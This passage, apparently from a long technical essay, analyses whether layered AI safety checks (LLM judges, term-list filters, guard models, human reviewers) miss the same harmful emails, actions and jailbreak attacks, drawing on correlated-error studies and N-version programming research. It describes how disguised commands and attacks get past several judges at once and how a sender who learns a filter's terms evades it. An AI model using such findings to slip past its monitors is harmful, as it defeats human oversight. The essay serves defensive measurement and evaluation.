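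GPT-5.5 had looked slightly more independent in the main test, where its pairs with Anthropic judges counted as 1.34 to 1.44 independent layers. But its answers were collected earlier, in much larger batches and without a record of the exact model version, so Yang doesn't attribute the difference to the vendor.

DeepSeek behaved more like the rule layer on harmless actions. Each raised 17 false alarms on 246 actions, and six of those alarms were on the same actions. Two layers that seldom miss the same attacks can still block the same legitimate work, although six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

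Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* covers more vendors on a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation (φ) between two models' errors was 0.39. It was 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and for the two Meta models, hardly more than the 0.39 average for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs of models were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

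These results include only two same-company pairs, so they don't rule out a larger vendor effect. On another task, in which the judges chose the better of two answers, same-company pairs exceeded the rest by 0.11. But judges from different companies also overlapped substantially on both tasks, which matters more to an operator who plans to get independent layers by changing supplier.

Kohli's effective number counts votes, but the data also allow a rough estimate for layers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and the geometric mean of their error rates was about 32%. If each wrong answer counted as a miss, and one correct judge were enough to stop a case, n_mult would be about 2.6 for nine judges. This number can't go into a risk register, because a classification error isn't a safety miss. But the judges' errors overlap heavily on this measure too, so the overlap isn't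 just a product of averaging votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a larger benefit from mixing model families. Its 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and it concludes that a new family adds more than a new prompt. Even if every judge came from a different family and every pair had a correlation of 0.34, Kish's formula would give at most about 2.9 effective votes, however many judges the shop added.

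### More capable models make more similar mistakes

The most natural way to choose two judges is to pick the best model from each of two vendors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect such pairs to make some of the same errors. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

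They then estimated how this agreement depends on what two models have in common:

| Change in the pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | Not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company for how often two models agreed on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, a shared company or architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy. On both, two accurate models from different companies agreed on wrong answers more often than two mediocre ones did.

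In one extreme case, Kim and colleagues also found that text-unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so no dependency table would have revealed one. An operator can record only what vendors disclose, so different names in the vendor column are weak evidence that two models have different origins.

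Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, while φ depends on how often both go wrong. A judge that can only pass or block a harmful email has one way to be wrong, so two judges that both miss it always agree. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to φ. They subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, and divide by the most that chance leaves room for:

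similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful emails. If they were independent, they would both catch the same email 81% of the time and both miss it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of emails by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two judges with equal miss rates and only two possible verdicts, this equals φ. On multiple-choice questions, the full measure, CAPA, also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

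Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. Kohli's results fit this pattern. When he kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Going from nine judges to seven would by itself have lowered it only to 2.09, so the best judges' errors were also more correlated than the full panel's.

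More overlap between layers doesn't necessarily mean less safety. Two judges that each miss 10% of cases, and whose misses correlate at φ = 0.4, together let through 4.6%. Two better judges that each miss 5%, with a φ of 0.6, let through 3.1%. The operator should still choose the second pair, but should expect it to miss about 12 times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying the judges' individual miss rates.

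Kim et al. and Goel et al. compared models from early 2025 or before. Kohli's panel was somewhat newer, but all three studies mainly tested knowledge and reasoning rather than the detection of harmful requests. Their results make it less plausible that two leading judges are independent, but they don't give a figure for a stack that runs current models.

### A judge that resembles the model it checks

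Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges also give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate when the questions were multiple choice. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

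The chemical company's judge runs on the same model as the drafter. A judge from another vendor would avoid that, but it could still favour a drafter whose mistakes resemble its own.

The company could adapt a measurement that Ghanem proposes for this problem in software security. The company would collect dangerous drafts from its own drafting model and a comparable set from other sources, then divide the judge's miss rate on the first set by its miss rate on the second. If the judge misses 15% of the first set and 10% of the second, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would be consistent with independence between drafter and judge. The two sets need to be about equally hard to judge, or the ratio will partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

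### The precedent of antivirus engines

Security researchers asked similar questions about antivirus software long before LLM judges existed. *Diversity for Security*, a 2011 conference paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, tested 32 vendors' antivirus engines on 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. The initial analysis suggested that combining products could significantly improve detection. In a related paper, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, the same researchers wrote that safety-critical industries commonly use diverse layers but that evidence of their effectiveness was rare. Gashi and colleagues published another study of combined antivirus products in 2013. Yang describes this work as his own question applied to an earlier class of detector.

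All 32 were signature engines, which look for known patterns, so the gains came from combining vendors rather than mechanisms. Yang found the opposite for AI judges. A plausible explanation is that antivirus companies build their pattern lists from different malware samples, while language model developers train on much the same text. If so, the chemical company might gain more by giving its output filter another supplier's term list than by adding another vendor's judge. None of these studies tests this for AI systems, and results from malware that happened to reach a decoy computer don't show how well the company's filters would stop an attacker who studies them.

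### Deciding on credit before a test

The design of two layers is better evidence against their independence than for it. The company's two filters use the same term list, so it can decline to count them as independent layers without running a test. But the Google and Writer models make almost identical mistakes despite having no known connection, so different entries in every column of the dependency table mean only that the reviewer found no shared cause.

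The company therefore shouldn't count another vendor's judge as an independent layer. If it needs a planning figure before it can test, it could use the range of φ that Yang measured between judges. Two judges that each miss 10% of harmful emails would then together let through 4.0% to 6.4% of them. A cautious reviewer would leave the figure at 10%, since Yang tested the judges on actions, not customers' emails.

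A rule layer beside a judge is a better candidate for credit, but the main unknown is its miss rate in the company's own domain. To measure it, the company needs harmful emails that the people who wrote its term list have never seen, because a test on familiar ones would give the same misleadingly low 6%. It can then run the list on the emails that the judge misses. Suppose the judge misses 100 out of 1,000 and the list catches 40 of those. Both layers miss the other 60, so the joint miss rate is 6%, which already accounts for the list's accuracy and its overlap with the judge.

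That 6% holds only for senders who don't know the list. Someone who learns its terms can avoid all of them, and the judge would then be the only layer that could stop the email.

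## Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

The judges that Yang tested missed many of the same harmful actions, and adding a judge from another vendor barely changed that. The judges may share a weakness that comes from similar training, or some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as harmful.

The chemical company's next purchase depends on which explanation is right. If two of its layers share a weakness, it can reduce the overlap by replacing one with a layer that lacks that weakness. If the emails are hard to catch, an equally accurate replacement may miss the same ones.

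Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions produce. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

### How difficulty alone makes layers fail together

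*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separately written programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. It measures the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on x.

Suppose someone picks two of these programs at random. On any one input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

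joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The second is never negative, so uneven difficulty can only add joint failures.

The same reasoning applies to safety layers. Suppose the company receives 1,000 harmful emails, half of them easy and half hard. Each of two layers has a 1% chance of missing an easy email and a 19% chance of missing a hard one. On any given email, the two layers fail independently.

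| | Easy emails | Hard emails | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the first layer | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Missed by both layers | 0.05 | 18.05 | 18.1 |

Suppose half of all emails are easy to classify and half are hard, and two layers each miss 1% of the easy emails and 19% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each layer misses 10% of all emails, but 1.81% get past both, compared with 1% if the layers' misses were independent overall. An email that gets past the first layer is probably a hard one, so the second layer misses about 18% of those emails instead of its usual 10%. The extra 0.81 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across the two groups, since each group's rate is 9 percentage points from the average and 0.09² is 0.0081. The two layers are equivalent to 1.74 independent layers with the same 10% miss rate, although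 they share no components.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that randomly chosen programs fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. They consider equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. Even if the average difficulty is low, failures aren't independent when difficulty varies between inputs.

The model also gives the miss correlation for two layers that each miss a fraction p of cases:

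φ = variance of θ / (p(1 − p)).

In the example φ is only 0.09, but a more uneven mix of emails can push it much higher. If about 18% of the emails are hard, and each layer has a 50% chance of missing each of those and a 1% chance of missing each of the rest, its overall miss rate is still 10%, but φ is 0.4. Yang measured values of 0.33 to 0.60 between judges. Correlations of that size are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a shared weakness.

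The error grows with the number of layers. With four layers like those in the table, 0.065% of the emails would get past all of them, six and a half times the 0.01% found by multiplying their miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect for majority voting. In one illustration with assumed difficulties, a system needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, though five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

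These results are averages over all the programs that might have been picked. Two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, even if some inputs are harder than others for the population they came from. Eckhardt and Lee compare judging independence from one pair of programs to calling a coin biased after it lands heads twice.

### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allow for programs developed in different ways, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of a case for the two kinds, then

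joint failure rate = (average of θ_A × average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. The table pairs the first layer from the worked example with three possible second layers, each of which misses 10% overall.

| Second layer's chance of missing an easy or hard email | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 19% | 1.81% | 0.09 |
| 10% and 10% | 1.00% | 0 |
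| 19% and 1% | 0.19% | −0.09 |

The last layer is no more accurate than the others, but its pair lets through about a tenth as many emails as the first pair, because each layer does well on the emails the other tends to miss. Multiplication is also correct in the middle row, even though difficulty varies for the first layer, because it is enough for one of the two layers to be equally reliable on every case.

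Under this model, adding a different kind of layer can help even when difficulty causes all of the overlap. For example, Yang's cloud actions were harder than the rest for the rule layer but easier for the judges.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

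Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random tests and compared their output with that of a version that earlier researchers had tested heavily. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson don't state how many shared failures they would expect if the programs failed independently, but the individual failure rates imply about 127, a tenth of the observed number.

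A shared education doesn't explain the overlap well. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 tests, and two programs from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all of them.

Each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One affected program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and all 37 of those failures coincided with failures of the first.

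However, the same mistake didn't always make programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

Knight and Leveson discuss several explanations for the common mistakes. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, and the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble. Compilers and tests may also catch one-off mistakes more easily, so that a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes are common to several programs. They thought a flaw in the specification was an unlikely cause because earlier researchers had already found and fixed problems in it.

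The programs also shared a function for comparing numbers with limited precision, which Knight and Leveson gave to every programmer. That limited precision contributed to the cosine failures. So even this experiment, which they designed to test independence, doesn't cleanly separate failures caused by hard problems from those caused by shared tools.

In the original paper, Knight and Leveson answered two likely objections to their experiment, that student programmers were unrealistic and that their backgrounds were too similar. They pointed out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had written a program with several of the common mistakes. After publication, some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described their work inaccurately.

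Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption for this one application and did not know whether the result extended to others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption predicts, not that it never works. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

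### Attempts to divide the overlap in AI stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much of the overlap among their layers comes from difficulty. They scored each harmful request by how often the attack succeeded against the bare model, then calculated how strongly the layers' failures remained correlated after adjusting for that score. They left out the guard model.

| Target model | Average φ between layers | After adjusting for difficulty | Share due to difficulty |
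|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.585 | 0.171 | 71% |
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.187 | 34% |

They also fitted a statistical model of the kind Eckhardt and Lee describe, in which each request has the same difficulty for every layer and the layers otherwise fail independently. On Vicuna, this model predicted an average φ of 0.487, 83% of the observed value. With the second type of attack, which used a language model to reword requests, the first method gave a share of 48%.

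Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the share depends on the conditions of the test. When the attack succeeds on most requests, as it did on Vicuna, the choice of request explains most of the variation. Measurement error may also contribute to the lower figure for Llama-2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests and three runs per request give a rough estimate of difficulty. Adjusting for a rough estimate removes too little of the correlation, and what remains can be mistaken for a shared mechanism.

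"Difficulty" is also a debatable name for this score. A request scores as easy for the attacker if the bare model gives in to it, but all seven layers protect that same model, so the score reflects the model they share as well as the request. If a company changed the model underneath its layers, different requests might get through.

Yang's layers judge proposed actions directly, so he had no bare model to measure against. For each pair of judges, he scored an action's difficulty by the fraction of other layers that missed it. Multiplying the two judges' miss rates predicts how often both would miss the same action if their misses were independent. He calculated how much of the excess over this prediction the difficulty score could explain. The result depended on which layers he used to score difficulty and on whether he counted a referral to a human as a catch. The table shows 95% intervals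 in brackets.

| Layers used to score difficulty | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% (45.0–62.7%) | 61.8% (54.9–68.7%) |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% (21.3–42.3%) | 48.1% (39.7–56.6%) |

The intervals for the lowest and highest shares don't overlap, so more data of the same kind would not reconcile them. Yang withdrew an earlier draft's lower bound of about 47% after finding how much the result depended on the scoring layers. He explains that the rule layer's misses are weak evidence of which actions are hard for judges, so including them weakens the difficulty score.

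Yang also tested directly whether disguises, such as encoding a command so that its text looks harmless, were a possible shared mechanism. If disguises fooled all the judges in the same way, disguised actions should have got past two judges more often than other actions of similar difficulty. In eleven of twelve tests, they did so less often. But in the tests of a narrower category of disguises, at most three disguised actions got past any pair of judges, so Yang could rule out only a strong effect.

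On RedCode-Exec, the other team's benchmark of harmful commands, difficulty explained more of the overlap. When referrals were counted as catches, it accounted for 76% to 91% of the excess joint misses between the rule layer and a judge, and 58% to 69% of those between judges. Some of those commands were evidently hard for both text patterns and language models.

### Why failures alone cannot identify the cause

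Yang concludes that his data can't determine the share, because difficulty is estimated from other layers' failures. A calculation with invented numbers shows that such an estimate can be badly misleading.

Suppose that the company runs four similar judges. Each misses 10% of harmful emails, and any two of them together miss 1.81%. There are two possible causes:

- **Difficulty.** Half the emails are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier example.
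- **A shared fault.** A gap in their training makes all four judges miss the same 1% of emails. Each also misses about 9.1% of the rest, independently of the others.

The miss rates of single judges and pairs are identical in these cases, so the company can't use them to tell the cases apart. Instead it follows Yang's approach and uses two judges to score difficulty for the other two. It sorts the emails into three groups by how many of the scoring judges missed them, then multiplies the other two judges' miss rates within each group.

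| | If difficulty is the only cause | If a shared fault is the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate when neither scoring judge missed the email | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Miss rate when one scoring judge missed it | 17.9% | 9.1% |
| Miss rate when both scoring judges missed it | 19.0% | 58.8% |
| Joint miss rate predicted from the groups | 1.14% | 1.44% |
| Excess joint misses attributed to difficulty | 18% | 54% |

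When difficulty causes all of the excess, the method attributes only 18% of it to difficulty, because two judges are too few to tell easy emails from hard ones when both usually catch either kind. When difficulty causes none of the excess, the method still attributes 54% of it to difficulty, because the scoring judges have the same fault as the judges under study and mark every affected email as hard.

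With more scoring judges, the company could eventually sort the emails almost perfectly in the first case and attribute nearly all the excess to difficulty. But more judges with the same fault would only make the second answer worse.

The results in the right-hand column would be the same if 1% of the emails were so cryptic that no judge could recognise them, so a better statistical method wouldn't remove the problem. To find out whether those emails are hard only for judges with a certain gap in their training, someone has to test a judge without that gap.

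For the same reason, the overlap that remains after adjusting for difficulty may reflect difficulty that the score didn't capture, so it doesn't prove a shared mechanism. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the overlap in their own data could also come from how the benchmark's designers wrote the requests, or from the automated grader that marked every result.

### Decisions that do not depend on the cause

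The joint miss rate is valid whatever its cause. If 18 of 1,000 harmful emails get past two layers, the company faces the same risk from those emails whether they are hard to catch or the layers share a fault. Knight and Leveson made the same point about software, where the reason programs fail on the same input doesn't matter operationally. n_mult is also valid whatever the cause, because it depends only on miss rates.

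The company also doesn't need to know the cause to test a particular replacement on the emails that got past its current stack. Yang's rule layer caught most of the actions that three judges had missed, so the actions it caught were hard for judges but not for a list of patterns.

The cause of the overlap matters when the company has to predict the effect of a change it hasn't tested, such as a future version of a judge. The estimated share of the overlap due to shared difficulty is a poor basis for that prediction. Even if the estimate is 70%, replacing a layer might remove more than 30% of the overlap, because different cases may be hard for a different kind of layer.

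### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers have to change a shared component and keep everything else the same to find out whether it causes joint failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed propose doing this with the model that their layers protect. If that model causes the remaining overlap, training it to refuse harmful requests more robustly should lower the correlation between the otherwise unchanged layers.

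The correlation between layers was lower on Llama-2, which refuses more, than on Vicuna, but the tests on these models don't amount to that experiment because the models differ in many other ways. The correlation between repeated attacks with no layers present was also lower on Llama-2, at about 0.30 compared with 0.62 on Vicuna, so the lower correlation between layers can't be attributed to a change in what the layers share.

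A similar experiment for judges could use two base models and two sets of safety training data. Researchers would train several judges on each combination and test them all on the same harmful cases. If the failures of judges with the same base model overlap more than those of judges with different ones, after allowing for differences in accuracy, the base model contributes to their joint failures. Grouping the judges by training data instead would show the effect of that data. If every pair overlaps equally, the cause is either difficulty or something that all the judges still share, such as text that both base models learned from. Human ratings of how hard it is to see each case's harmful purpose would help distinguish these two explanations, because the ratings don't depend on any model's failures.

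The chemical company can run a small version on its two filters, which share a term list, by giving the output filter another supplier's list and testing both filters again on the same emails and drafts. If the output filter's miss rate stays at about 10% but the joint misses fall, the shared list was part of the cause. If its miss rate falls as well, the new list may simply be better.

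## How much data an estimate needs and how long it lasts

The company would judge whether a new term list helped by comparing how many emails got past both filters before and after the change. Estimating an effective number also requires counting these joint misses. Accurate layers produce few of them, so the company needs more test cases to measure a good stack than a bad one.

### When nothing gets through

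Suppose the company tests n harmful emails and none gets past every layer. The true joint miss rate, P, could still be above zero. If the emails are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of P at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 emails without a joint miss, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such emails get past every layer.

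Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 recommendation that doctors report upper limits for complications that have not yet occurred. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, likewise found no errors of one kind among 20 items and reports an upper limit of 13.9% rather than a rate of zero.

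To show that layers with a miss rate of g are worth m independent layers, the company needs an upper limit no higher than gᵐ. That takes about 3/gᵐ cases without a joint miss:

| Miss rate of each layer | Worth two layers | Worth three layers | Worth four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 24,000 | 480,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 3 million | 300 million |

Even these numbers are optimistic. Three independent layers that each miss 10% would let through three of 3,000 emails on average, so they would have only a 5% chance of stopping every email and passing the test. If three emails do get through, the upper limit on the stack's miss rate is about 0.26%, and the company can claim at least 2.6 layers. To claim at least 2.9, it would need roughly 50,000 emails.

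*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to produce harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall from 1 to about 0.07. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds only to 0.77. A few hundred emails can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about one layer's miss rate but very little about the whole stack's.

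Kaur's calculation also assumes roughly independent trials. If the company writes 100 dangerous requests in 30 wordings each, it has 3,000 emails. But a stack that misses one wording may well miss other wordings of the same request. Kish's formula gives a rough correction. If the results for two wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 emails carry about as much information as 309 independent ones. A clean result would then support a claim of only two layers instead of three.

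The company also can't check its results after every batch and stop as soon as the ordinary limit looks good enough, because each check adds another chance of stopping on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs a limit that stays valid under repeated checks, for the related problem of failures unlike any seen so far. The simplest form of the method requires inputs drawn independently from one fixed source, and attackers' inputs are unlikely to meet that condition.

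### Why a clean test gives only a lower bound

With no joint misses, the upper limit on P gives a lower bound on n_mult:

n_mult ≥ ln(3/n) / ln g.

For layers that each miss 10% of cases, the lower bound on the effective number of layers is about 1.5 after 100 cases with no failure of the whole stack, 2.5 after 1,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. The bound rises with the size of the test even if the stack stays the same. A company that ran 100 cases and recorded 1.5 as its estimate could be badly undervaluing a good stack, but it would have no evidence for recording 4.

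In the collection of actions that AgentTrust's developers had used to tune the rules, none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and a judge. The estimates for those pairs are therefore only lower bounds, which Yang calls censored. They ranged from 1.39 to 1.56, well below the 1.86 to 2.09 he measured on all 560 harmful actions.

One or two joint misses are not much better than none for making an estimate. Yang's five-layer stack had two. To estimate the uncertainty, he repeatedly drew new samples of 560 from his own cases, and 13.7% of those samples contained no joint misses.

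Correlations become unstable for the same reason. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through about 1% of attacks on Llama-2. They found pairwise correlations of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70 between its three runs. They conclude that this kind of analysis works for weak layers but fails for strong ones, and they offer no solution.

### No detected correlation is not independence

In Yang's main test, the rule layer's misses had no detectable correlation with any judge's. This does not establish independence, because a real correlation can easily go undetected when there are few joint misses. He therefore also ran equivalence tests, in which the researcher decides in advance how large an association would still be negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger.

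Yang's main limits were odds ratios of 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no association. The 90% intervals for the rule layer and each judge were:

| Judge | Referral to a human counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 | 0.70 to 2.74 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 | 0.81 to 2.61 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 | 0.34 to 1.62 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 | 0.51 to 1.59 |

Only the interval for Sonnet with referrals counted as misses lies inside the limits, and that result did not hold after correcting for testing four pairs. With referrals counted as catches, three of the pairs had too few joint misses to pass, even if their measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. Two layers that each miss 10% would need roughly 700 cases to have any realistic chance of passing, and two that each miss 1% would need nearly 60,000.

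Yang also tried a looser limit, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30, and all four pairs passed. As a negative control, he had planned to run the same test on pairs of judges, and he had stated in advance that the limit could not certify independence if a clearly correlated pair passed. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet were such a pair. With referrals counted as catches, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 of the 560 actions. Sonnet missed 5 of those 8, but only 17% of all actions. Their φ was about 0.15. Because their miss rates differ so much, it would have been only 0.27, still within the limit, if Sonnet had missed all eight.

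The looser limit would have been a poor standard even for layers of equal accuracy. Two layers that each miss 10%, with a φ of 0.30, have a joint miss rate of 3.7% and are worth only 1.4 independent layers. With an odds ratio of 2, the edge of the stricter limits, the same two layers would still have a joint miss rate of 1.7% and be worth 1.8 independent layers.

Yang wrote the plan after analysing an earlier set of verdicts, so it was not blind. He already knew that one odds ratio, 2.19, was outside his main limits, but he kept the limits and reported the failure. He concludes that he detected no correlation but did not establish independence.

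### Counting a referral to a human

A layer that passes a case to a human has neither stopped it nor let it through. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions in Yang's test, while the other judges did so for between 2 and 17. He reports that the scoring of these referrals reversed five conclusions:

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
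| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 caught after the other three judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
| n_mult for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Some of these are changes of degree more than reversals, but counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better every time. It went from looking ordinary to looking by far the most accurate judge. Under that rule, a judge that referred every action would have a miss rate of zero without stopping anything itself.

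Yang's test had no human to act on referrals, but the chemical company employs a reviewer, whom it lists as a separate layer. If the company counted the judge's referrals as catches, it would credit the reviewer's work twice, once to the judge and once to human review. It should count each referral as a miss by the judge and then record whether the reviewer stopped the draft.

### Wrong labels and unlucky runs

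A harmless email that someone has mislabelled as harmful will get past every good layer, and the company will record a joint miss. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful emails would, on average, all miss the same three emails out of 3,000. Three mislabelled emails among the 3,000 would double the number of joint misses to six and lower n_mult from 3 to 2.7. The company can check every joint miss by hand, since there are so few.

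Yang's test started with 224 cloud actions. A human annotator disagreed with the original label on 31 of them, and the final set excludes those. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also removes borderline cases that a working system would have to handle.

Tests of attacks on a language model also require judging whether the model's reply was harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used another language model as the grader. When they gave it the same material twice, with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, its verdict changed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. Two layers that produced identical replies could therefore appear to differ. To reduce this, they graded each distinct reply five times and took the majority verdict.

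The grader also refused to mark 240 of 8,003 replies. A second grader found that 167 of the 240 were harmful, so counting refusals as failed attacks would have made most layers look better than they were. One of the researchers then labelled 618 replies, most of them difficult, and judged 494 to be harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raised the measured attack success slightly but did not change the main finding that no pair of layers overlapped detectably more than repeated attacks with no layers.

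Repeated attacks can vary more than the labels. On Llama-2, the first two runs with no layers had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of layers exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna. A third run added correlations of 0.237 and 0.171, lowering the average to 0.304, and eight pairs of layers then exceeded that average. The correlations varied so much that Alotaibi and Ahmed could no longer draw a conclusion for Llama-2. Attacks on this model rarely succeeded, so a few different outcomes could change the correlation substantially.

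### Models that change without notice

An estimate also depends on which model produced the verdicts. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of his judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. A field in each response names the model that answered, and for 36 of those 50 batches it was the only evidence of the switch. The other 14 had another sign, such as a refusal.

Because of the switch, the older model judged 79% of the harmful cloud actions but only 32% of those in the tuning collection, so comparing Opus's results on the two would partly mean comparing two models. Yang had planned to use only the batches from the more common version, but that would have left him with 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so he kept both versions and disclosed the change.

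Performance can change a lot between versions of a model. With referrals counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in the main test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat with fixed versions. Sonnet 4.6 also raised 76 false alarms, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The version doesn't explain everything, because an earlier collection recorded as Sonnet 4.6, which used larger batches and slightly different instructions, had only 6 false alarms.

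Requesting a dated model version may not be enough to keep a system fixed. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months, 69,600 times in all. Each response carried a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind it. Even the most stable name, a dated one, returned 37 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean, and a new code may reflect a hardware or software change that has little effect on verdicts. The experiment shows that a model's name doesn't identify one fixed system, but it doesn't show that the model's safety changed.

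Providers have ordinary reasons to make such changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mentions that they may use a smaller or compressed model to save money, or reroute requests when demand is high. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider may alter a model in response to new jailbreaks. This could improve a judge, but it would still make an old estimate out of date.

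A company can detect some changes cheaply. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, but only 23% of the services checked on one large marketplace reveal them. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text of 200 responses and costs under 16 cents in fees. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It needs a copy of the expected model for comparison, so it can't check a judge whose developer keeps the model private.

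### What a rough estimate can settle

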